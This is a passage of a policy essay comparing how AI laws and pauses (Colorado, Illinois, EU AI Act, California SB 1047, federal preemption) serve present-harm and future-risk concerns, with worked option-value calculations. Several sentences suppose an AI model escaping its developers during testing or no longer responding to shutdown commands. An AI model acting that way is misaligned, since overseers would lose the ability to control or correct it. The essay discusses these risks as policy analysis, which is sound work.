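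Nobody can yet say how well the law works, because it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Colorado adopted the detailed rules on 19 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the rules' adoption to ask a court to block the law, and that the attorney general can't enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Jones Walker says the court order also protects companies from enforcement over anything they do before that date. People can still sue under older anti-discrimination laws. The new law divides liability in those cases between the developer and the organisation that used the software, according to their share of fault. It also cancels contract terms that would make one company pay for another's discrimination.

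Colorado's penalties could exceed those in Illinois. Colorado's maximum is $20,000 per violation, so an employer that wronged 1,000 applicants might face $20 million if each applicant counted as a separate violation.

Colorado's law does very little about future catastrophe. Its duties would not apply to a model that escapes during testing, because that model hasn't yet helped anyone make a decision about a job or a loan. The Illinois Act does cover this stage, because it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

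### Rules based on computing power

Computing power only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold could therefore catch many models no longer at the frontier. It could also miss a dangerous model trained more efficiently. The findings of another bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly state that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks later, and that the state may then need another law.

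The compute threshold still has an advantage for future-risk advocates, because a developer can estimate how much computing a training run will use before it begins, when nobody yet knows who will use the model or for what. Present-harm critics need rules based on how a system is used, since a simple regression that is harmless in weather forecasting may do serious harm when a benefits office uses it. A legislature could pass both kinds of rule, but raising or lowering a single threshold would not satisfy both groups.

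Monitoring computing hardware follows the same logic as the threshold. Governments could make the owners of large data centres report big training runs, make cloud companies check who is renting their machines, or track where the most advanced chips go. Frontier training needs thousands of these chips, so monitoring would make it harder to train a model in secret. An international limit on training would be almost impossible to enforce without it.

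Monitoring customers who buy computing power would do almost nothing for people whom existing systems harm. Calculating a benefit score, for example, takes too little computing power for any monitor to notice. Some critics might also object that monitoring customers is another kind of surveillance. That objection is fair if a scheme collects details of every customer, but much weaker if it covers only the few able to train a frontier model. Future-risk advocates could therefore make monitoring more acceptable to these critics by keeping it narrow, even if the critics never come to want it.

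### Licences and open-weight models

A licence would let a regulator stop a company from training or running a frontier model until the company had shown that the model was safe enough. Illinois has a weaker rule. From January 2027, large developers need a current disclosure statement on file to operate in the state, but this lists facts such as their owners and addresses, and they don't have to prove anything about safety.

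Advocates who want to stop or slow the AI race have good reason to prefer a licence, because it applies before harm occurs. Present-harm critics could like that it puts the burden of proof on developers, but they have reason to fear that it would favour large companies. If a licence costs $10 million, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 10 per cent for one earning $100 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recommended licensing to the US Senate in May 2023, which did not reassure people who suspected that the largest companies wanted to keep out competitors.

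Regulators could reduce this conflict by charging fees in proportion to revenue, exempting models well below the frontier, and refusing licences to companies that mistreat data workers. The last condition would address a concern of present-harm critics. It would also give regulators another reason to reject applications, which might suit advocates who want fewer frontier models but not those who want the most careful company to develop advanced AI first.

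Open-weight models divide the sides more deeply. Anyone can download one, remove its safeguards and run it where the developer can't monitor it. If the model later turns out to help people make weapons, the developer can't recall every copy. Future-risk advocates therefore often want limits on releasing the most capable models. But open weights also let outside researchers examine a model for bias without the company's permission, and let a hospital run one without sending patients' records to a technology company.

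Openly releasing AI models also contributes to present harm. People have used downloadable image models to make sexual pictures of women and children, and a company can't cut off a user who runs the model on their own computer. Campaigners against such images may want limits on open release that other present-harm critics oppose.

A rule limited to one kind of model might not hurt the other side much. A legislature could restrict the release of models that help with biological weapons while still allowing the release of weaker language models. But someone would have to test for that danger reliably, and the science of measurement is poor. The Illinois Act is milder and doesn't stop developers from releasing models. It counts making a frontier model available for others to use, modify or copy as deploying it, so a developer that publishes the weights must also publish a transparency report.

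### Limits on data centres

Limits on building data centres reverse the usual pattern, because they do more about present harm than about future risk. Neighbours may avoid noise, heavy water use and higher electricity bills without having to show that AI itself is dangerous. The limits apply whatever a data centre is used for, so they treat storing hospital records, streaming video and training a frontier model alike.

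This bluntness also makes local limits a poor way to reduce the risk of catastrophe. As Masley argued, a company that can't build in one town will usually try another. It may choose one where residents are poorer or less organised, and then the harm to neighbours moves too. Someone who wants fairness between towns might prefer rules on water, noise and electricity prices that apply everywhere.

A national moratorium, which Senator Bernie Sanders called for in December 2025, could do more to slow frontier training, since companies would have to build data centers abroad or make do with those they had. It might also push training into countries with weaker rules. The two sides could well support the same moratorium for different reasons, but they would probably set different conditions for lifting it. Residents might accept a company's offer to pay for its own power plant, but that would not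 reassure people who fear what the company plans to train.

### The European Union's attempt to do both

The European Union's AI Act combines the two approaches. It imposes duties on the makers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". By default, that category includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The Act also treats some uses as high-risk, whatever the model's size, including deciding who gets or loses public benefits. It would therefore probably cover a score like the Dutch one, and a public authority would have to assess how the score might affect people's fundamental rights before using it.

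Both sides get something from the rules on general-purpose models. Every provider must publish a summary of its training data, a weaker version of what the DAIR writers demanded in 2023. Providers of the riskiest models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

The two halves now follow different timetables. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. The high-risk duties were due to begin that month too, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys.

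The Commission's main explanation for proposing the delay in November 2025 was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies needed to comply, and that several countries were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules. The general-purpose rules had neither problem, because the Commission enforces them itself and companies could already follow a code of practice. The dates alone therefore don't show that Europe gave up protection from present harm to concentrate on future risk.

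Politics also played a part in the delay. Goodwin groups the EU's agreement of May 2026 with other responses to concern about overregulation, and digital-rights groups called the wider package a rollback of people's protections. In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies had asked the EU to pause both sets of rules for two years, but only the high-risk rules were delayed. None of this suggests that future-risk advocates had bargained those rules away, though the delay has the same effect on a benefit claimant in 2026 whatever the reason for it.

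A clearer conflict between the two concerns arose over the code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the rules on general-purpose models. Early drafts included large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that signatories had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks to consider. Civil-society groups objected, and so did members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act, because the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions harm to fundamental rights.

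The narrower list can be defended on the grounds that discrimination usually depends on how an organisation uses a model, and a laboratory can't test for every use in advance, so the high-risk rules are a better place to deal with it. But this defence weakened when the EU postponed those rules. Until they begin, people who suffer discrimination must rely mostly on older equality and data-protection law.

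The final code, published in July 2025, was a partial compromise. Every signatory with a model of this kind must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, but they have more freedom to decide that they have found none. The code therefore explicitly requires most of what future-risk advocates wanted, but how far it addresses the concerns of present-harm critics depends heavily on each company's judgement.

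xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security, and rejected those on transparency and copyright. The following spring it sued Colorado over the law on algorithmic discrimination. A single company can't show what the whole industry wants, but xAI evidently found some rules about catastrophe easier to accept than rules about its data or its products' effects on particular people. Meta refused to sign any of the code, so companies don't all prefer the same side's rules.

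### The policies compared

Nobody has measured most of the effects in the table, so the entries are judgements about what each policy would probably do.

| Policy | Present harm | Future risk | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| More public expertise | Helps if staff work on it | Helps if staff work on it | Any system the agency oversees |
| Better measurement | Helps with tests for bias and errors | Helps with tests for dangerous abilities | Whatever the budget pays for |
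| Audits under the Illinois Act | Almost none | Some, limited by the company's own plan | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Public incident register | Helps | Helps | Depends on the definition of an incident |
| Disclosure of data and test results | Helps, especially with training data | Helps, especially with test results | Systems affecting rights or safety, in Arnold and Toner's version |
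| Liability | Helps most where victims can identify who harmed them | Weak against the largest disasters | Developers, users of the software, or both |
| Colorado's law on decisions | Some, mostly after the decision | Almost none | Important decisions about people, with an exclusion for fraud prevention |
| Monitoring of computing hardware | Almost none, some cost to privacy | Helps detect large training runs | Chip owners, cloud companies and their largest customers |
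| Licences for frontier developers | Little, and may strengthen large companies | Could be large if the regulator is competent | Companies training the most capable models |
| Limits on open-weight models | Mixed: less abuse, but less outside scrutiny | Helps prevent misuse of the most capable models | Developers that publish model weights |
| Local limits on data centres | Helps neighbours, or moves the harm elsewhere | Very little | Buildings, whatever they run |
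| EU rules on general-purpose models | Some, through training-data summaries | Moderate, mainly for the riskiest models | Model providers, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations |
| EU high-risk rules | Potentially large, but postponed | Little | Listed uses and regulated products, whatever the model's size |

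## What restricting development does to later choices

Several of these policies would stop or slow speculative development, meaning work on unbuilt systems whose benefits and harms are both still conjectural. People who want to restrict it often say that doing so keeps options open, because a government can permit a system later but can't undo a catastrophe. Opponents reply that restrictions also remove options, because laws can stay in force after the reasons for them are gone, research can move abroad, and people may die waiting for treatments that AI could have helped to find.

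### Too early to know, too late to change

The British academic David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they don't understand its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are plain, companies have invested in the technology, people have arranged their lives around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British Royal Commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

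Both groups of AI critics face Collingridge's dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to change before its harms are clear. The Dutch tax office could easily have dropped its risk score before its procedures depended on it, but the wrongful accusations that would have justified doing so came later. A company can cancel a training run today, but proof that a system is uncontrollable might arrive only once the system is running. By then it might be impossible to switch the system off, whereas the Dutch state could still switch off its score after the harm, although this came too late for many families.

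Collingridge thought foresight would often fail, so he preferred technologies and decisions that people could easily correct after a mistake. He did not conclude that governments should block new technologies, and a restriction would also fail his test if nobody could repeal it.

### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out how to value this kind of flexibility in the 1970s, mainly for environmental decisions. The founding papers are Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974). OECD's *Quasi-option value* works through the usual example, a forest that a government could clear for farming. The government knows roughly what the crops would be worth, but not whether the forest contains valuable genetic material. It can't undo the clearing, but if it waits, it can still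 clear the forest after biologists have searched it.

The same reasoning applies to an AI system. Suppose a system would bring a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 10 per cent chance that it is dangerous, in which case building it would cause an irreversible loss of 150. If the government holds the system back for one period, researchers will find out whether it is dangerous.

| Choice | If the system is safe (90%) | If it is dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
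|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 20 | 20 − 150 = −130 | 5 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait one period, then decide | 10 | 0 | 9 |

Waiting is better than either option in the first two rows. It gives up the first period's benefit, but lets the government build the system only if it turns out to be safe. An analyst who compared only those two rows would recommend building at once, because 5 is more than 0.

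Economists measure quasi-option value in different ways. The OECD prefers to define it as how much more waiting is worth than the best choice available to someone who must commit now, which is 9 − 5 = 4. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, define it as what the coming information is worth to someone who has already held off building. Without the information, building in the second period would be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so that person would not build and would get 0. With it, they can expect 9, so the quasi-option value is 9. Fisher and Hanemann compare this to a tax on building now. An analyst who overlooked the coming information could subtract 9 from the 5 that building now seems to be worth, get −4, and correctly decide to wait.

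Fisher and Hanemann stress that building now can still be better than waiting when quasi-option value is positive. If the first period's benefit were 15 instead of 10, building now would be worth 10 and waiting would still be worth 9. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for holding back applies more widely than economists generally recognise, but fails for people who are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

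The example makes two assumptions that matter a great deal for AI. The first is that the government will lift the restriction if the system proves safe. If there is a chance *q* that it never does, waiting is worth 9 × (1 − *q*), which falls below 5 once *q* exceeds 4/9, or about 44 per cent. The second is that researchers will learn the truth. If they succeed with probability *r*, waiting is worth 9*r*, because a government that has learned nothing will still not want to build. Waiting is then no longer the best choice once *r* falls below 5/9, or about 56 per cent.

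A restriction can pass each test separately but fail when the two are combined. If there is a 25 per cent chance that it never lifts and a 70 per cent chance of learning the truth, waiting is worth 9 × 0.75 × 0.7, or about 4.7, slightly less than building now.

The calculation also depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which is disputed. With these benefits and this loss, waiting beats building now only if the chance of danger is above 1 in 14, or about 7 per cent. Someone who puts it at 5 per cent should build at once. The OECD describes a similar finding about forests in Costa Rica, where quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than basic questions such as what the forest was worth to the rest of the world.

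### Whether anyone learns while waiting

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish uncertainty that can be resolved without development from uncertainty that only development can resolve. For example, a government can study a forest without cutting it down, but it has to drill to find out how much oil lies under the seabed. The argument for waiting still holds in the first case, while the argument for some development gets stronger in the second. They thought most environmental questions were of the first kind, but whether this is true of AI is an open question.

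People can learn some things about AI without building more capable systems. Researchers can study how existing models deceive people, and auditors can use past cases to test a score for benefit claims before any claimant depends on it. But the behaviour of a much more capable system may be hard to study before one exists.

Building a small version first would often be a good compromise. In the example, suppose a trial at one tenth of the full scale reveals the truth and has one tenth of the benefits and losses. The trial and the decision that follows are together worth 8.6, nearly as much as waiting. A city could do something like this by trying a risk score on a few hundred families and checking every result.

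If even the small version can cause the full loss of 150, as an AI that escaped its developers might, the same trial is worth −4.9. A trial therefore makes good sense for many of the systems that worry present-harm critics but may be the worst choice for those that worry future-risk advocates.

If the loss were 15,000 instead of 150, building now would be absurd, but waiting for a test could also go wrong, because the test might pass a dangerous system. If it missed more than about 0.6 per cent of dangerous systems, a government that relied on it would do worse than one that never built the system. This is a fairly good argument for a prohibition rather than just a pause, provided that those who want one are right about the stakes.

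In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) estimates how much time safety research would need if a regulator promised both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to limit the delay to development, so that a rival doesn't take the lead. The numbers are judgements from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In this scenario the final system would be 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If the company developing it devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole process about 17 months. The regulator has at most 30 months, made up of the 18 that development would take anyway and 12 of delay.

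If safety research turns out to be less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, no schedule can keep both promises. Gan points out that nobody has measured this productivity, and that the regulator has to write the rules before anyone does. But one schedule would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent at full speed to 8 per cent, even if research is only just productive enough for that schedule to keep both promises. In exchange, customers would lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services.

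### The price of delay

Nick Bostrom has made the best-known arguments about the harm of delaying technology, and at least one of them implies that safety should come well ahead of speed. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that every second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies loses the chance of more than ten trillion human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

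The case for developing AI quickly is stronger for someone who counts only people alive now, because a delayed benefit may come after they have died. Bostrom (2026) makes this case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that shared human goals might cure most of what kills them.

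If people now have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if nobody aged, then building superintelligence at once raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

That result depends mostly on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same formula would give a limit of 33 per cent.

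A developer could also wait while safety research makes the system less dangerous. The best delay depends on how fast that research goes. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent. In Bostrom's basic model, waiting isn't worthwhile if research removes only 1 per cent of the remaining risk each year. At 10 per cent a year, the best delay is about nine years. At 90 per cent, it is less than two, because the work is soon done. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after a system is ready, when researchers can examine the system itself. He therefore advises moving quickly towards the capability and then perhaps pausing briefly before using it widely.

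Bostrom adds that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, so giving them priority would favour launching sooner. This argument is awkward for anyone who opposes AI development on behalf of the worst off. But it assumes that the worst off would receive the treatments, and Bostrom leaves most questions about who benefits for other work. Automated systems in the Netherlands flagged poor families as suspects, so those families might reasonably want evidence that they would benefit before they support an early launch.

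Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's claims are more limited. He writes in an introduction to the online version that the paper omits important factors, including the view that counts future generations. On that view, his 2003 argument would still favour safety.

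### How a pause can backfire

Even a pause of the right length might have bad effects, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen. One is a burst of progress when the pause ends, because chips and algorithms may keep improving in the meantime. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so a company that stopped capability research for a year and then resumed it with the usual share of its computers would have four times as much computing power for that research and would advance about twice as fast as before. Society would also have had no practice with the intermediate models.

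The work might also move to countries or companies that care less about safety. If the pause exempts national security, the work may move to the armed forces, where the public can see less of it. A government that enforced the pause strictly enough to prevent this would need considerable surveillance powers. Bostrom thinks a worldwide ban is the kind of pause most likely to permanently block superintelligence's benefits, because no country would be left to continue the work. He is more comfortable with a leading company using part of its lead to take extra precautions, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up.

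A pause can also protect the companies that are already ahead, and licensing raises the same worry. If a pause stops everyone from training a better model, the firms with the best existing models keep their customers without having to compete for them.

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) says he thinks campaigns to slow AI have sped it up. He says warnings that superintelligence would be immensely powerful made ambitious people want to build it. DeepMind's founder met its first investor, Peter Thiel, at an event held by the institute now called MIRI. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and helped to found OpenAI months later. Landau-Taylor says he raised this danger with leaders of the movement in 2013, and that they agreed it was plausible but didn't explain why the benefits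 would be greater. He expects a government convinced of AI's importance to fund military research instead of stopping the work.

These episodes show that warnings about a technology can attract people to it, but not how much later the same systems would have appeared otherwise, since companies had strong commercial reasons to build them. They are also better evidence against founding or funding a careful AI company than against legal limits, which the movement had hardly tried in those years.

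Landau-Taylor also disputes the campaigners' assumption that governments will handle AI better after a delay. He thinks American institutions are getting worse, so a delay could easily push the critical moment into a less competent period, and he would rather improve the institutions themselves. His concern is a good reason to want more public expertise, which both groups of critics have reason to support anyway. It is a weaker argument against delay, because a government that handles AI badly now may not do better with less time to prepare.

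In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to central control of AI partly because of how it would affect later choices. They think drastic measures against superintelligence will make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. If restrictions leave everyone relying on a few models, a flaw in one can affect everyone. If a dangerous model escapes the restrictions anyway, society has had less practice in defending itself. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead build resilience, for example by using AI to find weaknesses in software before criminals do, and they want governments to gather more evidence about the risks.

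This approach keeps options open by making mistakes easier to survive. It works well against fraud, cyberattacks and many of the harms that present-harm critics describe, and many of its measures are worth taking whoever is right about superintelligence. But it depends on society surviving the first serious failures, which people worried about losing control of AI doubt.

### The case for slowing down

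Until about 2022, even people who feared extinction from AI rarely considered trying to slow it down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues that they had dismissed the idea too quickly. Grace points out that the world restrains valuable technologies all the time, including nuclear energy, human cloning and geoengineering. Countries have often adopted similar limits without signing an agreement with each other. A delay also gives eight billion people another year to do something useful about the problem, and public opinion or relations between countries may change in that time.

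Her answer to the worry about rivals uses some simple games. In one of them, two countries each have 10 units at stake and building AI costs 1. If one country builds alone and everyone survives, it takes the other's 10. If either country builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that both lose everything. These are one country's expected results:

| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
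| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

The best choice is to do whatever the rival does, so two countries that trusted each other could both hold back, and neither would gain by cheating. If the stakes stay the same but the danger changes, a country should always build when the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent and never build when it is above 90 per cent. Grace chose the numbers for illustration and only wants to show that a race isn't inevitable. But the results also suggest that governments that think the danger is small will find it hard to stop competing, even if stopping together would leave each better off.

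Grace responds to the fear that a halt would last for ever by writing that delay is "probably finite by default". But a finite delay can still be long, as one of her own examples shows. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A for roughly three decades, from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people worldwide each year.

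Leaving development unrestricted also closes options, so a legislature that does nothing may have fewer choices in five years than it has now. Once a welfare office has dismissed the staff who used to assess claims by hand, it can't easily stop using its software. A company that has grown rich from an AI product can pay lobbyists to protect it. Users who have downloaded an open-weight model keep their copies whatever a later law requires. Grace also worries that powerful AI could let someone lock in their own values.

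### Restrictions that ended and one that lasted

In the worked example, *q* is the chance that a restriction is never lifted, and earlier cases suggest what affects it. In July 1974, a group of scientists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The following February, researchers met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with precautions based on how risky each experiment seemed. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them in the late 1970s, as experiments suggested that much of the work was safer than people had feared. By 1982, American doctors could prescribe insulin made with recombinant DNA.

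This restriction was easy to lift because the scientists who asked for it wanted to resume the work, they were worried about a question that laboratories could answer, and an agency had the power to loosen the rules step by step.

Genetically modified crops in the European Union went differently. The EU stopped approving new ones in the late 1990s. The delay may have made sense at first. A study from 2000, cited by the OECD, suggested that it had a positive quasi-option value, meaning that there was value in learning more before making a choice that might be irreversible. The EU began approving modified crops again in 2004, mostly for import. In 2025, its farmers were still growing only one commercially, a maize approved in 1998. Since 2015, national governments have been able to ban cultivation for reasons such as farming policy or land use, without disputing that a crop is safe. The EU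 has recently moved to loosen its rules for some gene-edited plants, so even this restriction may not be permanent.

Safety research alone could not end the European restriction, because safety was only one of the objections. Some people disliked the power of seed companies, and others wanted to protect traditional farming or let shoppers choose. The long restriction may have been a success for people who held these views.

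This creates a problem for any alliance that restricts AI without agreeing on the reasons, because having several reasons can help to pass a restriction but make it harder to remove. If three groups support a pause and each must be satisfied before it ends, it may last much longer than any of them intended. Suppose each has an 80 per cent chance of eventually being satisfied, independently of the others. The chance that all three will be satisfied is then about 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), which leaves a 49 per cent chance that the pause never ends, just above the limit of 4/9 in the example.

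The AI companies' own pauses in 2026 had nearly the opposite weakness, in that they were temporary. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and held its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later, it began releasing its next model, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

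These pauses were unlikely to become permanent, because the companies lose money while they wait. But the companies also decided what they had to learn before resuming. OpenAI announced another, broader pause in September after further incidents, which suggests that the first had left serious problems unsolved. This time it set no end date and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

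A law restricting development could expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, or it could name a test for lifting the restriction and an independent body to judge the results. The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence set two conditions for lifting the ban: broad scientific agreement that the work can be done safely, and strong public support. It included no test for either. If a law has a fixed expiry date, companies could wait for it, and the danger might not be over by then.

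### What a pause leaves running

A pause on new systems doesn't reduce harm from existing ones. If a benefit score already in use does 3 units of harm in each period, that harm totals 6 over two periods in every row of the worked example. Because the total is the same for every choice, the ranking doesn't change, and none of the choices reduces the harm to claimants.

Future-risk advocates face a similar problem. Gan separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of having a model in use. A pause removes the first danger while it lasts, but the second continues, and reaching the same capability more slowly means being exposed to it for longer.

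Some pauses could increase present harm. One option listed by the AI Futures Project would stop companies from improving their most capable models and devote all their computing power to customers. In Gan's scenario, customers normally get 45 per cent of it, so the computing power behind existing products would more than double. Someone who thinks chatbots are already hurting their users would not welcome that, though it would be good if the products were useful and safe. A pause that moves the spare computing power into safety research avoids that increase and does more to reduce future risk.

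For present harms, the argument about waiting often favors acting sooner. The OECD notes that a government which delays action on climate change may save money it would otherwise have wasted, but the planet keeps warming, so both acting and waiting have irreversible effects. Similarly, a legislature that postpones a rule on welfare algorithms until it has better evidence keeps its own options open, while families lose homes or years of their lives that no later law can give back.

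### The options each side wants to keep

Everyone in this debate can say they want to keep options open, because they mean different options. Future-risk advocates mainly want humanity to remain able to stop AI development, and some also want to keep the option of building superintelligence later. Bostrom's argument is about the option of living long enough to benefit from superintelligence, which matters most to people who are old or ill.

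Present-harm critics are more concerned with what particular people can refuse. A claimant may want a human to decide the case, and a worker may want to turn down constant monitoring. Outside researchers want to examine a model without its maker's permission. A worldwide halt to frontier training would secure none of these, and a strict limit on releasing models could take away the researchers' independent access.

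The two sides come closest to agreeing on the ability to withdraw a system already in use. A law could require a public agency to keep enough trained staff to work without its software, and a frontier developer to show that it can shut a model down and move its customers back to an earlier one. People who file claims with the agency would benefit even if superintelligence is impossible. The requirement on developers would offer something to people who fear losing control of AI, but a shutdown plan is only useful while the model still responds to shutdown commands.

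## What happened when the two groups campaigned together or apart

In August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Since then, present-harm critics and future-risk advocates have helped defeat a federal ban on state AI laws and have signed joint declarations. But by December 2026 Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law that either group wanted.

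### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or damage of at least $500 million. The bill also included whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster for researchers and small companies.

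Three organisations sponsored California's SB 1047, which in that state usually means helping to write a bill and steer it through the legislature. Two were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety and Encode Justice, a youth group. The third, Economic Security California Action, campaigns mainly about poverty and concentrated economic power, so the text was not purely the work of people worried about extinction. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women urged Newsom to sign it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic said after some amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

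Other potential supporters of a law on AI companies had doubts about the bill. Mozilla, Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI worried about its effect on open models. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, complained that it focused on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and job losses.

In his veto message, Newsom similarly objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. A critic of the Dutch risk score could agree, but the veto did nothing for people in the Dutch parents' position. A separate California bill against discrimination by automated decision tools had failed in the legislature a few weeks earlier.

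Newsom signed other laws on present harm from the same session. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and another covers identifying AI-generated content. Both are close to what the DAIR writers had asked for in 2023. The attention SB 1047 attracted evidently did not stop those bills from passing.

Nobody knows whether more support from present-harm groups would have saved SB 1047. Companies and investors had lobbied hard against it, and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had called for its defeat. In September 2025 Newsom signed a successor bill by Wiener, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's requirements that developers undergo annual audits and be able to shut a model down.

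### Ninety-nine votes to one

Preemption is a federal law or order that stops states from making or enforcing their own rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have kept states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Both groups fought the provision, which threatened state rules on deepfakes or hiring software as much as future rules on frontier models.

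More than 100 organisations, including civil-rights and labour groups, wrote to Congress against the moratorium. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaign on risks from advanced AI, also lobbied against it, as did 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect children and her state's musicians, whose voices AI can copy. She negotiated a weaker version, withdrew her support, and then proposed removing the moratorium altogether. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

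The senators were less united than the margin suggests. After the compromise collapsed, even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it. The governors and attorneys general also had their own powers to defend, and might have won without any AI campaigners.

Still, this is the clearest success in the record. An alliance was possible because the two groups could oppose the same measure while wanting different laws. Suppose 40 members of a 100-seat legislature want a law on discrimination, 35 want a law on frontier models, and 25 want neither. Without vote trading, both bills fail, but 75 members have a reason to vote against a measure that would rule out both laws for ten years.

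### Preemption after the vote

The Trump administration then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. A coalition of civil-rights organisations condemned the order in a statement published the next day (Lawyers' Committee, 2025). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns on privacy and civil liberties, argued that a president has no authority to abolish state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC also opposed a White House legislative framework in March 2026 and a Federal Trade Commission proposal in July that would have treated some state AI laws as invalid.

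In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a bill that could have split the two groups. Their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, while freezing state laws on AI development for three years. Advocates focused on future risks might have accepted the freeze in exchange for audits of the companies that matter most to them, but critics of present harms would have had much less to gain.

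The bargain pleased few people. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and named labour unions and consumer advocates as part of the backlash. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze, which they expected technology companies to use in court against many kinds of state laws.

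The two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could keep their general laws, protections for minors and rules for organisations that use AI.

This changed who stood to lose. Much of Colorado's law on automated decisions would probably survive, because it mainly regulates the organisations that make those decisions, but a new state law modelled on the Illinois audit requirement probably would not. In return for national rules, the bill would therefore mainly displace the kind of state law that future-risk advocates had recently been winning. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, continued to argue that Congress should match the strongest state protections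 rather than remove them.

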